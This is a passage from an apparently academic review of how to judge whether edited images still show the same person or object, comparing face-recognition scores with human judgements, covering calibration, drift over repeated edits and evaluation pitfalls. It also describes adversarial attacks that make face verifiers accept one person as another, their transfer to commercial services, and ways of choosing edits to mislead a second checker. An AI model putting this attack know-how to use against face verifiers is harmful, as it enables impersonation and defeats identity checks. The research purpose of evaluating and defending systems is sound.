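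The second method needs only one photograph. It redraws only the region marked by a mask, and a depth map helps the generator keep the shape of the face. For 11 local edits, such as changing the hair colour or adding a hat, ArcFace rejected 19% to 29% of same-person pairs, compared with 15% for the originals. With BLIP-Diffusion, another editor, ArcFace rejected 78% to 96%.

Masking works less well for expressions because the mask has to cover the face. Banerjee, Mullangi and colleagues found that the generator then produced invented facial details and "random faces". Age and gender edits create a similar difficulty because they often need to change the features people use to recognise someone. LLaVA detected the requested age in 98% of the masked method's "old" and "young" images, but the researchers report no false non-match rates for these edits.

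*FlowID* (Ripoll, Bertoin and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches in a tool that removes injuries from photographs of the dead so that relatives can identify them. It fine-tunes a generator on the single photograph being edited and works out the mask automatically. Ripoll and colleagues also tested it on photographs of uninjured people, changing hair colour, beards, glasses and expressions. The average identity-preservation score was 0.77, but it fell to 0.61 without the mask and to 0.52 without fine-tuning. They scored only the images in which the edit had succeeded. The averages combine all the edits, so we can't tell how much of the remaining loss came from changes of expression.

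### What people saw in synthetic faces

Liang and colleagues asked people whether edited faces still showed the same person. They used a GAN to create 600 faces, which they call "pseudo-identities" because the faces don't belong to real people. For each face, they made two younger and two older versions, and also edited the expression two steps in either direction. They also varied the pose and lighting.

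This gave 12,000 pairs that were meant to show the same person. The data set has 17 images per face, so the 600 starting images can form only 9,600 pairs with their edited versions. The other 2,400 seem to compare a starting image with itself, which would make them trivial.

Nine people judged each pair, choosing from "likely same", "possibly same", "not sure", "possibly different" and "likely different". Liang and colleagues converted the answers to numbers from 0 (likely same) to 1 (likely different), removed the two highest and two lowest, and averaged the other five. In their main analysis, an average of 0.3 or less meant "same person". Suppose five judges answer "likely same" (0), two "possibly same" (0.25) and two "likely different" (1). Both "likely different" answers are removed, and the middle five average 0.1, so the pair counts as the same person.

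Liang and colleagues plot the judges' confidence at each step of the age and expression edits, but give no percentages. They describe a similar pattern for all the attributes. The judges generally accepted the pairs meant to show one person, but disagreed in a significant number of cases. Liang and colleagues attribute these cases to generator errors or to normal variation in how people see faces.

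The study therefore supports the view that a moderate edit to age or expression usually keeps the perceived identity, but it does not show at what point people begin to see someone else. The steps are also distances in latent space, so one step can add more years to one face than to another. Because the two images in a pair often had nearly identical hair, the judges may have relied on the hairstyle, which would probably change over thirty years in a real woman.

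The three recognisers in the study were more sensitive to pose and expression than to age and lighting. Real ageing may affect recognition more than synthetic ageing does, because a synthetic older face can keep the original's hairstyle, pose and lighting.

### How edited ageing compares with real ageing

Real faces change with time, so an accurate ageing edit should lower the similarity score. *Does Face Recognition Accuracy Get Better With Age?* (2019) found that the average score for two photographs of the same person generally fell as the time between them increased, for all three recognisers it tested. *Longitudinal Study of Facial Biometrics at the BEZ* (2025) also found a gradual decline, but its size varied considerably between recognisers. In the second study, scores varied more between photographs taken on the same day than from one day to another. If a face edited to look thirty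 years older scores as high as a photograph taken on the same day as the original, the editor may have added little more than wrinkles.

Good face recognition systems can still recognise adults after about a decade of ageing. *Longitudinal Study of Child Face Recognition* (2017) cites a test of a commercial system on two large photo collections, in which 99% of people still scored above the threshold for a 0.01% false match rate after 10.5 years. Children's faces change faster. In *Longitudinal Evaluation of Child Face Recognition and the Impact of Underlying Age* (2024), the share of correctly accepted pairs declined noticeably once more than four years had passed.

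These results don't show that the editor is at fault whenever a recogniser rejects an artificially aged adult. The 99% comes from a different recogniser and different photographs from those in the studies of edited faces, where error rates were often high even for unedited pairs. Ten years is also much less than the thirty our attacker added. A fair test would use the same recogniser on real photographs of the same people taken thirty years apart.

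Human judges need a similar baseline, because people are bad at matching photographs of strangers. *Individual differences in emotion regulation and face recognition* describes a 2013 experiment by Megreya and colleagues in which participants correctly matched 90% of same-person pairs when the photographs were taken on the same day, but 70% when they were taken several months apart. In the paper's own experiments, accuracy fell similarly, from 91.2% to 76.7%. According to *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, earlier studies found that errors increase by 20% when the photographs are taken more than a year apart.

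If strangers reject 30% of artificially aged faces, the editor hasn't necessarily changed the identity in 30% of cases, because strangers might reject as many pairs of real photographs of the same person. Liang and colleagues suggest comparing judgements of their synthetic pairs with judgements of real people's photographs.

### Drift over repeated edits

An attacker may need several edits, and each one starts from the previous output, including its errors. Ren and colleagues applied four instructions in a row and measured the identity-preservation score after each one. GPT-Image-2's score fell from about 0.71 to 0.53, and Nano Banana 2's from about 0.65 to 0.50. When they added the identity product sold by their employer, Phota Labs, GPT-Image-2's score fell only from about 0.79 to 0.70.

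Identity drift may not explain all of the decline. The sequences included instructions such as "turn to the right", "add sunglasses" and "zoom out". A real photograph of the same woman, turned away, wearing sunglasses and far from the camera, would probably also score lower than a clear portrait. In the same benchmark, GPT-Image-2 averaged about 0.71 for large faces and 0.56 for small ones. The smaller decline with Phota's product suggests that the instructions don't account for the whole decline, but scoring comparable real photographs would show how much of it they do account for.

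Independent figures also show a substantial decline in facial similarity. Nair, Pandit and Kerner (2026), in *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing*, tested six editors on sequences of four edits, producing about a million images. They compared each edited face with other photographs of the same celebrity and used the highest similarity as the score. For most of the editors, the score was on average 22% to 33% below its starting value. GPT-Image-2's score in the Phota benchmark fell by 25%, from 0.71 to 0.53.

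The two figures measure different things. Nair and colleagues average the drop over all four steps, while the 25% applies after the fourth. If the score fell by the same amount at every step, an average drop of 30% would mean a drop of 48% by the end. But their starting scores were unusually high. They selected photographs with a similarity above 0.95 in one data set and 0.85 in the other, which suggests that the comparison photographs included some near-duplicates. Almost any edit would lower a score that high.

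Similarity fell much more for some types of edit than others. On CelebA, excluding one editor that did badly on everything, the average drop was 19% to 28% for hair edits and 32% to 53% for pose edits. Some of the drop after pose edits comes from the recogniser, since Liang and colleagues found that similarity also falls when the same synthetic head turns. Nair and colleagues left out changes to the nose and jawline because these affect identity, and changes of expression because they are hard to judge. We can therefore learn little from their figures about the edits most likely to change who someone appears to be.

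Several papers on new editors describe similar problems. In *Latent-Identity Tuning in Text-to-Image Personalization Models* (2026), identity often drifted after a single large edit, such as adding a beard. *UnicEdit-10M* (2025) reports an average face similarity of only 0.30 between source and edited portraits in a rival data set, GPT-Image-Edit-1.5M. In one example, the edit changed a woman's apparent ethnicity, and an editor trained on such pairs could learn to do the same.

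Drift can be hard to notice as it happens. *Agent Banana* (2026) explains that when an editor repeatedly redraws the parts that should stay the same, they gradually take on textures that the generator favours, although each result may look realistic. *On-Policy Self-Distillation for Multi-Turn Image Editing* (2026) shows a chef whose appearance starts to change with the first edit and is substantially different by the tenth. That editor lacked a component designed to protect identity, and the complete version preserved the chef better. As with the gradual morph from a cat to a dog, comparing each picture only with the previous one can hide a large total change, so the judges should compare the final picture with the original.

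### Changing the person but keeping the attributes

A privacy tool may need to do the opposite of an attribute editor, replacing the person but keeping the apparent age and gender. Park, Shaheryar and colleagues (2025), in *FLUID*, do this by searching the latent space of a diffusion model for a suitable edit. Their program minimises

identity loss + attribute loss + 0.5 × mask loss.

The identity loss is e^(−D), where D is the distance between the original and edited faces in the embedding space of FaceNet, a face recogniser. The loss falls as this distance grows. The attribute loss penalises changes in another model's probabilities for 40 attributes, and the mask loss penalises changes outside the face.

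On photographs from CelebA-HQ, a high-resolution version of CelebA, one variant of the method reduced the average similarity between the original and edited faces to about 0.16. A gender classifier assigned the same label before and after editing in 88% of cases, and an age model assigned the same age group in 69%.

The result also bears on Yang and colleagues' idea that identity is a summary of attributes. If two faces can share nearly all of 40 attributes and still look like different people, the list leaves out much of what makes someone recognisable. So an attacker can't show that the edited woman is still the same person just by checking that her gender, hair colour and nose size are unchanged.

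The weak point is the evidence that the person changed. The program searched for a large distance in FaceNet's embedding space, so it may have fooled FaceNet while people still see the original person. Park and colleagues reduced this risk by measuring the final similarity with three other recognisers. They also showed pictures to 25 graduate students, who said that 38% of those made with FLUID looked as if they had been processed to hide an identity. But they did not ask the students whether the original and edited faces belonged to the same person.

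Whether an edit changes who is depicted determines whether a privacy tool protects people from being recognised by those who know them, and whether a verifier is right to reject the edited image.

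## Face-recognition scores as a test of preserved identity

Showing every edited face to human judges is slow, so researchers usually rely on a face recogniser to check whether an edit has changed the person. If R is the recogniser and R(x) is its embedding of a photograph x, the identity-preservation score for the edited version x′ is

s(x, x′) = cos(R(x), R(x′)).

The researcher counts the identity as preserved if s reaches a chosen threshold T.

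Suppose a verifier rejects the photograph of the thirty-five-year-old woman after an editor has aged it. The attacker wants to show that the verifier is wrong, and finds that a second recogniser gives the pair a high score. The argument from that score needs three premises:

1. The second recogniser gives high scores when people see the same person and low scores when they see someone else.
2. The second recogniser does not share the target model's errors.
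3. The threshold suits a pair made up of a photograph and its own edited copy.

Therefore the edited photograph still shows the woman.

### When scores and human judges disagree

The best recent test of the first premise comes from film production, where a studio may want to put an actor's face on a stunt double. *MYSTIQUE* (Cheng, Hyde and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method for this and compared it with others, using both face recognisers and human raters. Face replacement differs from attribute editing, but in both cases we need to know who the result depicts.

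Each method received up to 24 photographs of a person and had to put that person's face into a picture of somebody else. The researchers did this for 240 people and scored each result by its average ArcFace similarity to 24 other photographs of the same person. A real photograph of the person scored 0.677, and a photograph of a different person scored 0.011.

In the human study, raters saw three photographs of the person and two results, one from MYSTIQUE and one from a competing method. They chose which result looked more like the person and which looked more realistic. These trials also included celebrities, who don't contribute to the scores below.

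| Method | ArcFace score | Raters preferred it to MYSTIQUE for likeness | Raters preferred it to MYSTIQUE for realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| InSwapper | 0.715 | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| MYSTIQUE | 0.601 | – | – |
| Face-Adapter | 0.501 | 26.6% | 21.4% |
| GPT-Image | 0.414 | 62.6% | 85.0% |
| FaceDancer | 0.394 | 19.3% | 37.9% |

InSwapper had a higher ArcFace score than a real photograph, yet raters preferred MYSTIQUE's result in 98% of trials. FaceDancer scored much lower than InSwapper but won far more often. Across the eight rival methods in the main comparison, the rank correlation between ArcFace score and raters' preferences is about −0.29, which is compatible with no relationship given so few methods.

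A face generated by InSwapper can score higher than a real photograph of the person without looking more like them, because InSwapper generates it from the average embedding of the person's photographs. The individual embeddings vary with pose, lighting and expression, and their average is usually closer to each of them than they are to one another. If every pair of photographs had a similarity of 0.677, the average of 24 embeddings would have a similarity of about 0.81 to a new photograph. When InSwapper received only one photograph, its score was 0.606.

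The recogniser's score also depended little on the shape of the face. Cheng and colleagues tested this on computer-rendered characters, for which they could render the correct result. Their "leak" measure is 0 if the jawline of the replaced face has no effect on the result and 1 if the result copies that jawline. InSwapper's leak was 0.81. In tests of MYSTIQUE itself, changes to the training cut the leak from 0.82 to 0.33, but the ArcFace score rose only from 0.599 to 0.616. An editor that reshapes the woman's jaw while ageing her could therefore still get a high score.

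The human evidence is weaker than the 98% figure makes it seem, because realism may have influenced raters' judgments of likeness. InSwapper generates faces only 128 pixels wide, half the width of MYSTIQUE's, and raters also found MYSTIQUE's results more realistic in 98% of trials. Across all methods, raters chose the same result for likeness and realism 86.6% of the time.

The trials with GPT-Image suggest that realism may strongly affect judgements of likeness. Raters chose MYSTIQUE for likeness in only 28.5% of the 179 trials in which they found GPT-Image's result more realistic, but in about 28 of the other 32 trials (roughly 88%).

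Raters also had to choose one of the two results and did not say whether either showed the person. The study gives good reason to doubt that a higher score means a closer likeness, but it doesn't show that InSwapper's faces depict someone else.

### Hair, privacy tools and other reasons for a misleading score

Face recognisers respond to features that don't determine who someone is. Cheng and colleagues note that embeddings depend partly on hairstyle and hair colour. They describe an earlier face-swapping method, BlendFace, which trained its recogniser on images with replaced attributes to keep hair and similar cues from affecting the embedding.

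MYSTIQUE's results fit this account. When it generated the hair as well as the face, its ArcFace score rose from 0.601 to 0.638, and its score from another recogniser, FaceNet, rose from 0.647 to 0.706. This is only indirect evidence, because MYSTIQUE's identity input leaves out hair, and redrawing the hair may also have improved the outline of the face.

For attribute edits, sensitivity to hair can cause errors in both directions. Dyeing the woman's hair can lower her score even though she is the same person, and an editor that changes her face but keeps her hair can get a score that is too high.

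Some privacy tools lower the score on purpose. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Make Identity Unextractable yet Perceptible*, describe tools such as Fawkes, which people can apply to their photographs before posting them online. The tool looks for a faint pixel change Δx that solves

maximise D(R(x + Δx), R(x)), subject to ‖Δx‖ ≤ ε,

where D is the distance between two embeddings. The recogniser no longer matches the photograph to its owner, but friends see almost no difference. Anyone who took R's score as a measure of perceived identity would wrongly conclude that the picture now shows someone else.

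Wang, Zhang and colleagues consider this protection unreliable, partly because newer recognisers may no longer have the weakness it exploits. They propose a tool, PerceptFace, that replaces the identity in the face but tries to leave the person recognisable to friends. They assume that friends looking at shared photographs use the setting and a rough impression of the face, and rarely study the features closely. "People still recognise her" is therefore ambiguous, because a friend may recognise a woman from her coat and her kitchen when a passport officer who has only her face to go on may not.

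### A score trained on human judgements

If recognisers measure the wrong thing, one remedy is to train a model on what people see. In *AlignFace*, Huang, Zhang and Lim (2026) edited photographs of 120 people, changing between 3 and 15 attributes in each version from a list of 20 that included nose shape, jaw width and the distance between the pupils.

Seventy-eight participants saw an original face with two edited versions and chose the version more similar to the original. Another 611 participants did the same task but considered only one attribute, such as lip colour.

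The model estimates how much two faces differ in each attribute and combines the estimates:

overall difference = σ(β + f₁(c₁) + f₂(c₂) + … + f₂₀(c₂₀)).

Here cᵢ is the estimated difference in attribute i, and fᵢ is a learned curve that never falls as that difference grows. The constant β is also learned, and σ converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. Because the model adds up separate terms, a user can see how much each attribute contributed, which an ArcFace score does not show.

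AlignFace chose the same version as most participants in 87.0% of the test cases, where guessing would give 50%. The face recognisers ArcFace, FaceNet and CosFace agreed with participants significantly less often. When Huang and colleagues trained AlignFace on one of the two photograph collections and tested it on the other, agreement was between 79% and 81%. This is probably a better guide to its performance on new people, since the main test may have included people whose other photographs were in the training data.

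Both figures leave out the hardest cases, because the researchers discarded comparisons in which each version received between 30% and 70% of the votes. The participants judged similarity, and both edited versions might still have shown the original person. Face recognisers learn to ignore differences, such as lighting and make-up, that can make two pictures of the same person look less alike. Their poor results therefore don't show that AlignFace would be better at deciding whether two pictures show the same person, but they are a good reason not to rank editors by small differences in recognition scores.

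White and Asian participants were more sensitive to facial proportions and forehead height when judging faces from their own group, and to skin colour and cheek shape when judging faces from the other group. AlignFace also agreed better with people's judgements of faces from their own group. A single score therefore can't match every group of judges equally well, and researchers who use one to measure perceived identity need to specify whose perception they mean.

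### When an attack also fools the second recogniser

The second premise is that the recogniser used as a check doesn't make the same errors as the target model. An image made to fool one model often fools others, an effect called *transfer*. Qiu and colleagues measured transfer for SemanticAdv, their attack, which edits a photograph of Anna until a verifier accepts it as Beth.

The study used four recognisers, combining two network sizes with two training methods. It took the images that had fooled one recogniser and tested them on the other three, then did the same with images from a standard pixel attack.

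| How they made the images | SemanticAdv images that also fooled another recogniser | Pixel-attack images that also fooled another recogniser |
|---|---|---|
| For the same false match rate as in the test (one in a thousand) | 1.8% to 23.6% | 0.5% to 8.0% |
| For a stricter rate (one in ten thousand) | 61.7% to 88.8% | 21.8% to 61.7% |

The stricter setting covers only images made against two of the four recognisers. For those two, SemanticAdv's transfer rate at equal settings ranged from 10.8% to 23.6%, so the stricter setting still made a large difference.

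This is probably because SemanticAdv's program is not rewarded for moving the edited face closer to Beth once the pair matches. At the looser setting, an image may stop just inside the range that the first recogniser accepts, and a small difference in how another recogniser measures faces can put it outside. At the stricter setting, the program has to move the face much closer to Beth, so the image can lose some of that closeness on another recogniser and still pass at the looser threshold.

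The attack also worked on two commercial services that the researchers had not used to make the images. They prepared these images for an even stricter distance threshold of 0.30. At a false match rate of one in a thousand, Face++ accepted 67.7% of them as the other person and AliYun accepted 36.5%. At one in ten thousand, acceptance fell to 48.2% and 19.5%. These results are from 2020, and current recognisers may respond differently.

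Adding a second recogniser doesn't resolve whether the first was fooled, as the transfer rates show. Nobody checked whether the optimised faces had come to look like Beth, so two recognisers that accept the same face as Beth could both be fooled or both be right.

The same difficulty arises when an attacker wants the verifier to reject a genuine match. An attack might make a verifier reject 100 edited photographs, 20 of which really do show someone else. A second recogniser might then reject all 20, as well as some of the other 80 because the attack transfers to it.

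| Share of the 80 intact photographs that the second recogniser rejects | Total rejected | Share of rejected photographs that show someone else |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 + 8 = 28 | 71% |
| 75% | 20 + 60 = 80 | 25% |

The second recogniser rejects photographs that show someone else, but the attack can also make it wrongly reject photographs of the right person. Researchers need to know the transfer rate to interpret these rejections, and they can measure it only on photographs whose true labels are already known.

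A high score is more informative in this case. The attack pushes the score down, so transfer doesn't explain why the second recogniser accepts a photograph. In the example, every photograph it accepts still shows the right person, but only because we assumed that it rejects all 20 that don't. If the recogniser is insensitive to a changed jaw, it will accept some of those 20 too.

A researcher testing an impersonation should compare the edited face with photographs of both people, because it may match both. Wang and colleagues' paper on privacy tools cites earlier research in which images that successfully imitated another person could still match the original person. If an edited photograph of Anna scores as highly similar to both Anna and Beth, this suggests that the attack has fooled the recogniser without removing Anna's features, though the face may now look like a mixture of the two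 women.

Recognisers can also make the same errors when nobody is attacking them. In the MYSTIQUE study, ArcFace, AdaFace and FaceNet all gave InSwapper's results a higher average score than MYSTIQUE's, although the raters strongly preferred MYSTIQUE's. If the raters were right, using all three recognisers instead of one would have made the wrong conclusion about likeness look more secure.

### Thresholds for edited copies

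Developers usually set a recogniser's threshold using separate photographs, taken at different times and places. An edited copy has the same pose, lighting, expression and background as the original, unless the editor changed them, so it is easier to match than a separate photograph. In the extreme case, an editor that returns the photograph unchanged gets a perfect score of 1.

Cheng and colleagues report a result that shows how much this can matter. For training, they had an image generator replace the person in a photograph with someone of a different sex, age and facial structure while keeping the expression, pose, lighting and skin tone. They then measured ArcFace similarity for 500 photographs:

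| Compared with the original photograph | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Another photograph of the same person | 0.73 |
| A generated image meant to show a different person | 0.39 |
| A photograph of a different person | 0.01 |

The generated strangers were much more similar to the original than real strangers were. Part of this similarity is probably genuine, since the generator didn't change every feature. But a threshold that seems to exclude real strangers may be far too low for these images. When Cheng and colleagues cleaned up the photographs filed under each person's name, they linked two photographs if their average similarity on ArcFace and AdaFace was at least 0.30. That threshold may be sensible for photographs already filed under one name, but a typical generated stranger would probably meet it too.

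*Calibration* means finding out what a score implies for a given kind of pair. For edited photographs, a researcher would collect originals with their edited copies, have people judge which pairs show the same person, and calculate both error rates at each threshold. A threshold that accepts one in a thousand ordinary strangers might accept a large share of the edited copies of the woman's photograph that no longer look like her. The right threshold could also differ between edits, since dyed hair and a turned head lower the score by different amounts.

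A simpler precaution is to compare the edited face with photographs of the person other than the input. Cheng and colleagues did this with their 24 held-out photographs, avoiding any that were nearly identical to the ones the methods had received. Copying the input's pose and lighting then raises the score less. A real photograph of the person can also be scored this way, which gives a reference point for the edited face's score.

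*FaceShifter* (2019), which introduced another face-swapping method, used no threshold. It searched a set of faces for the one most similar to each result and reported how often that face belonged to the right person. The score depends on who else is in the set. If an edit ages a woman's face, the result may look nothing like her but still be closer to her photograph than to anyone else's.

### What a match-rate curve adds to the average

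An average score hides how the scores are distributed. A *match-rate curve* shows the share of edited images that reach each threshold,

M(T) = (number of edited images with a score of at least T) / (number of edited images).

Suppose every image from one editor scores 0.60, while half the images from another score 0.90 and the other half 0.30. Both editors average 0.60.

| Threshold | Match rate, first editor | Match rate, second editor |
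|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.50 | 100% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 0% | 50% |

The first editor's edits all pass at a threshold of 0.50, while half of the second editor's fail, but the second editor does better at 0.75. For this reason, the Phota benchmark of commercial editors reports match rates as well as averages.

The share of images that score below the threshold, 1 − M(T), equals the false non-match rate only if every edited image still shows the original person. Banerjee and colleagues make this assumption when they report false non-match rates for their edited faces. If some edits did change the person, some of the rejections counted as errors were correct.

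Todorov, Rot and colleagues (2026) use another safeguard in *SCOUT*, keeping each recogniser's threshold fixed when they edit the faces. They set the thresholds of four recognisers on unmodified faces, so that each accepted 1% of different-person pairs, and then changed one face in each pair. Choosing a new threshold after the edits could hide some of the damage, because a lower threshold would accept more of the altered faces.

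SCOUT changes the embedding directly and never edits the photograph. If u is the original embedding, of length 1, and d is a direction linked to an attribute such as baldness, the new embedding is

u′ = (u + αd) / ‖u + αd‖.

With strong changes (α = 1), the average false non-match rate rose from 0.20–0.33%, depending on the recogniser, to 0.41–0.43%. The most harmful direction raised it to 0.73%. If d has length 1 and is at right angles to u, the similarity between the old and new embeddings is 1/√(1 + α²), or about 0.71 at this strength. The recognisers therefore still matched nearly all the pairs after a considerable change to one embedding, but this doesn't show whether people would see the same person in a face with the new embedding.

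### Comparing editors at equal strength

An editing method can raise its average identity score by changing photographs less. Suppose a method fails on 40% of photographs and returns them unchanged, with a score of 1, while its successful edits score 0.50. Its average is 0.70. A method that succeeds on every photograph with a score of 0.65 would rank lower, even though its successful edits score higher.

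A fair comparison of identity scores holds the amount of requested change constant. Yao and colleagues did this by plotting the scores against the share of edits that succeeded.

Todorov and colleagues used a continuous measure of success. An image-and-text model rated how strongly each face showed the requested attribute, and the rise in that rating is the *attribute gain*. They increased the strength of each method and compared identity similarity at the same average gain. When adding glasses, SCOUT and the image editor StyleCLIP both reached a maximum gain of 0.93, where identity similarity was 0.90 for SCOUT and 0.71 for StyleCLIP.

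The similarity scores for StyleCLIP and SCOUT aren't comparable here, although the gains are. For StyleCLIP, the researchers ran the edited image through the recogniser, so any flaw in the picture could lower the score. For SCOUT, they compared the new embedding with the old one before generating a picture. SCOUT's score therefore depends on how far the method moved the embedding, and doesn't show whether a face generated from that embedding would match the original person. For a fair comparison, the researchers could generate SCOUT's faces and run them through a recogniser too.

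Todorov and colleagues point out that the comparison favours StyleCLIP in one way, because its starting point was already a reconstruction of the photograph. Its similarity therefore leaves out any identity lost in the reconstruction, which makes the 0.71 generous as a measure of what happens to a real photograph. SCOUT still has the advantage of skipping the picture.

For diffusion editors, the strength often depends on a setting called the *guidance scale*, w. At each step, the editor predicts the noise in the image once with the instruction and once without it, and combines the two:

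prediction = without instruction + w × (with instruction − without instruction).

A larger w makes the editor follow the instruction more strongly. Hu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Controllability-Fidelity Frontier in Diffusion Editing*, report that raising w from 3 to 12 lowered one editor's average identity score from 0.93 to 0.83 and increased a measure of how well the picture matched the instruction from 0.52 to 0.63. Reporting only the identity score at w = 3 would therefore make the editor look much safer than reporting only the score at w = 12.

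The exact figures deserve little weight because the paper's text and results don't always agree. For example, according to the text, InstructPix2Pix sacrifices identity to follow instructions, but its identity score of 0.92 is the second highest of the six editors. DragFlow, which moves parts of a picture, had the highest identity score, 0.98, and the lowest success rate on these attribute edits, 65%.

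### When the identity score is also a training loss

Many developers use a face recogniser while training an editor as well as when testing it. They add an *identity loss*, such as

1 − cos(R(x), R(x′)),

to the other losses. Training then adjusts the editor until the recogniser R finds its output similar to the original. If the same recogniser later gives the edited faces a high score, this mainly confirms that the training worked.

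The editor can reduce this loss by keeping the woman recognisable. It could also learn to add patterns that raise R's score but mean nothing to people, just as Doubinsky and colleagues' digit editor learned to get the desired output from its own classifier without adding a digit. Both methods produce the same high score, so the score doesn't show which one the editor used.

The usual precaution is to test with a different recogniser from the one used in training, as FaceShifter did in 2019. Cheng and colleagues trained part of MYSTIQUE with an AdaFace identity loss, so they used ArcFace for their main results. Their figures allow a rough check on whether training inflated the score. The table gives each method's score as a percentage of a real photograph's score from the same recogniser.

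| Recogniser | MYSTIQUE | InSwapper |
|---|---|---|
| AdaFace | 87% | 105% |
| ArcFace | 89% | 106% |
| FaceNet | 88% | 96% |

AdaFace was used to train MYSTIQUE, but MYSTIQUE scored no better on it than on ArcFace or FaceNet, so there is no sign that this inflated its score. InSwapper, which takes its identity input from ArcFace, scored above a real photograph on both ArcFace and AdaFace and below one only on FaceNet. A researcher who had replaced ArcFace with AdaFace as an independent check would therefore have missed InSwapper's inflated score. FaceNet isn't a perfect check either, because it was trained on the photograph collection that supplied the 240 people in the test.

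Another reason for caution is that SemanticAdv's images fooled other recognisers much more often when the attack had to go well beyond the threshold used in the test. An identity loss of the form above keeps rewarding higher scores long after the pair counts as a match. If the editor learns to raise the score without preserving identity, its edits may therefore also fool the recogniser held out for testing. This is an inference from attacks on single images and would need to be tested directly on trained editors.

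An attacker can also make the check unreliable without training anything. If the attacker makes 17 edited versions of the woman's photograph, scores each with a second recogniser, and submits the highest-scoring version that the target model still rejects, the selection favours versions whose scores are too high by chance. For a fairer result, a researcher would have to score the chosen image with a recogniser that played no part in making or selecting it.

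## When edits to objects and scenes change the category

An image editor used to repaint a car may return a picture of a different car. This matters to a system that tracks one particular vehicle, but the correct label doesn't change for a classifier that only has to output "car". With objects and scenes, the main risk to the true label is *class drift*, an unrequested change in the depicted thing's category.

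### Incidental, evidential and defining properties

Colour is *incidental* to the category "car", because a car can be any colour.

Stripes on a horse-like animal are *evidential*. They help people recognise a zebra, but a horse that someone has painted with stripes is still a horse. People who see only the picture have to weigh the stripes against everything else. If the two kinds of evidence are independent,

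odds of zebra to horse = odds from the head and body × weight of the stripes.

Suppose the head and body favour a horse by 20 to 1, and stripes are 1,000 times likelier on a zebra than on a horse. The odds are then 50 to 1 in favour of a zebra. If the head and body instead favour a horse by 10,000 to 1, the odds are 10 to 1 in favour of a horse, and people will see a horse with odd markings. An editor that also stiffens the mane and rounds the ears weakens the head and body's evidence for a horse. Judges who know that the picture may be edited should give the stripes less weight, since striped horses are no longer rare in that setting.

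A property is *defining* if a thing cannot belong to the category without it. Breeders divide Labrador retrievers into black, yellow and chocolate varieties, so a black dog cannot be a yellow Labrador, whatever its head and body look like. Being yellow is not enough, because the dog also has to be a Labrador.

The same property can play any of the three roles, depending on the list of labels. For example, an editor might turn a yellow Labrador's coat black and change nothing else.

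| Labels to choose from | Before the edit | After the edit | Role of coat colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | Dog | Dog | Incidental |
| Dog breeds | Labrador retriever | Labrador retriever, though some judges may now choose another black breed | Evidential |
| Labrador varieties | Yellow Labrador | Black Labrador | Defining |

An edit that keeps the fine label also keeps the broad one, since every yellow Labrador is a dog. But an edit can change the breed and still leave a dog, so an attacker who shows that the edited picture depicts a dog has not shown that it depicts the same breed.

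Some label lists mix the levels. ImageNet has a label for the sorrel, a reddish-brown horse, but none for horses of other colours. If an editor turns a sorrel grey, no label fits exactly, and the judges' answers will depend on how strictly they interpret "sorrel".

### Testing attacks with broader labels

Fine labels can make an attack look more serious than it is. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction*, object to tests in which an attacker asks for an image of a great white shark and succeeds if the classifier labels it "tiger shark". Broader labels also let an image change more before its true label changes. A slightly different snout might make "tiger shark" the better label, but the image would have to change much more to stop showing a shark.

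Their attack, InSUR, uses a diffusion model to generate images from written instructions instead of starting from a photograph. To test it, they group ImageNet's labels using WordNet, a database that records which things are kinds of other things. They manually remove groups that are too general and choose a suitable level from the rest. The instruction then names both the group and the specific label, as in "Realistic image of boat, specifically, canoe". The attack succeeds only if the classifier's answer is not any kind of boat.

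They also have the generator make a *reference image*, a similar picture without the attack. A limit on the distance between the two versions inside the diffusion model keeps them close. The main measure is

relative success rate = pairs with a correctly classified reference image and a successful attack / pairs with a correctly classified reference image.

Suppose the generator makes 100 pairs of images, each with a reference image and an attacked version, and the classifier is right about 80 of the reference images. It gets the attacked version wrong in 40 of those 80 pairs and in 15 of the other 20. The ordinary success rate is 55%, but the relative rate is 40/80, or 50%, because it leaves out the 20 pairs in which the classifier already got the reference image wrong.

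The next table compares InSUR with three other attacks. MI-FGSM is a pixel attack. SD-NAE and *VENOM* (2025) use diffusion models, and VENOM can take the category from a text prompt alone. The researchers made the pictures with access to one classifier, ResNet-50, and averaged the relative success rates over six classifiers, including ResNet-50. LPIPS uses a neural network's features to measure the visual difference between the reference image and the attacked one, with lower values meaning more similar pictures.

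| Attack | Success, ImageNet labels | Success, broader labels | LPIPS, ImageNet labels | LPIPS, broader labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InSUR | 62.0% | 47.9% | 0.031 | 0.033 |
| SD-NAE | 47.4% | 31.8% | 0.457 | 0.308 |
| MI-FGSM | 41.5% | 22.8% | 0.201 | 0.198 |
| VENOM | 34.4% | 34.9% | 0.023 | 0.043 |

In three other set-ups, InSUR succeeded 69.7% to 75.8% of the time with ImageNet labels and 55.4% to 57.4% with the broader ones. This drop of 14 to 18 points is at best a rough guide to the share of successes that only confused closely related classes, because the instructions and the attacker's goal also differ between the two tests, and VENOM's rate hardly moved.

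The reference image is also a limited safeguard. If the classifier labels it correctly, and not by accident, that suggests the generator drew the right kind of thing, but it doesn't show that the attacked version still depicts it. Hu, Wang and colleagues rely on the similarity between the two images to establish that. In the examples they describe, InSUR adds fog to a picture of a castle and changes the lighting around a jellyfish, both of which are incidental to the category.

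In InSUR's test with three-dimensional objects, the relative success rate was 92.2%, but ResNet-50 recognised only 21.5% of the objects without any attack, so the success rate covers only about a fifth of them. The rest may have been poor likenesses of their categories, or ResNet-50 may have failed to recognise good ones.

### How SD-NAE can fool its own generator

SD-NAE searches for an input to the diffusion model that makes the finished picture fool the classifier, by calculating how each change to the input would carry through every denoising step. Hu, Wang and colleagues point out that this search can also exploit the generator. When the prompt is for a castle, the search may push the generator into drawing something else, and a classifier that doesn't label the picture "castle" is then correct.

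InSUR is meant to reduce this risk. At each step, it predicts the finished picture in at most four jumps and uses that prediction to adjust the current picture. It also limits how far the picture can move from the reference version.

The evidence that SD-NAE's pictures drift consists of selected examples and the similarity scores; nobody counted how many pictures had left their category. Hu, Wang and colleagues conclude from the examples that SD-NAE disturbs the overall meaning of a picture more than InSUR does. An LPIPS of 0.457 fits that conclusion, but two pictures of the same castle, from different sides and in different weather, could also differ that much.

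Image quality would not have revealed the drift. On an automatic quality score, SD-NAE got 0.841 with ImageNet labels and InSUR 0.815.

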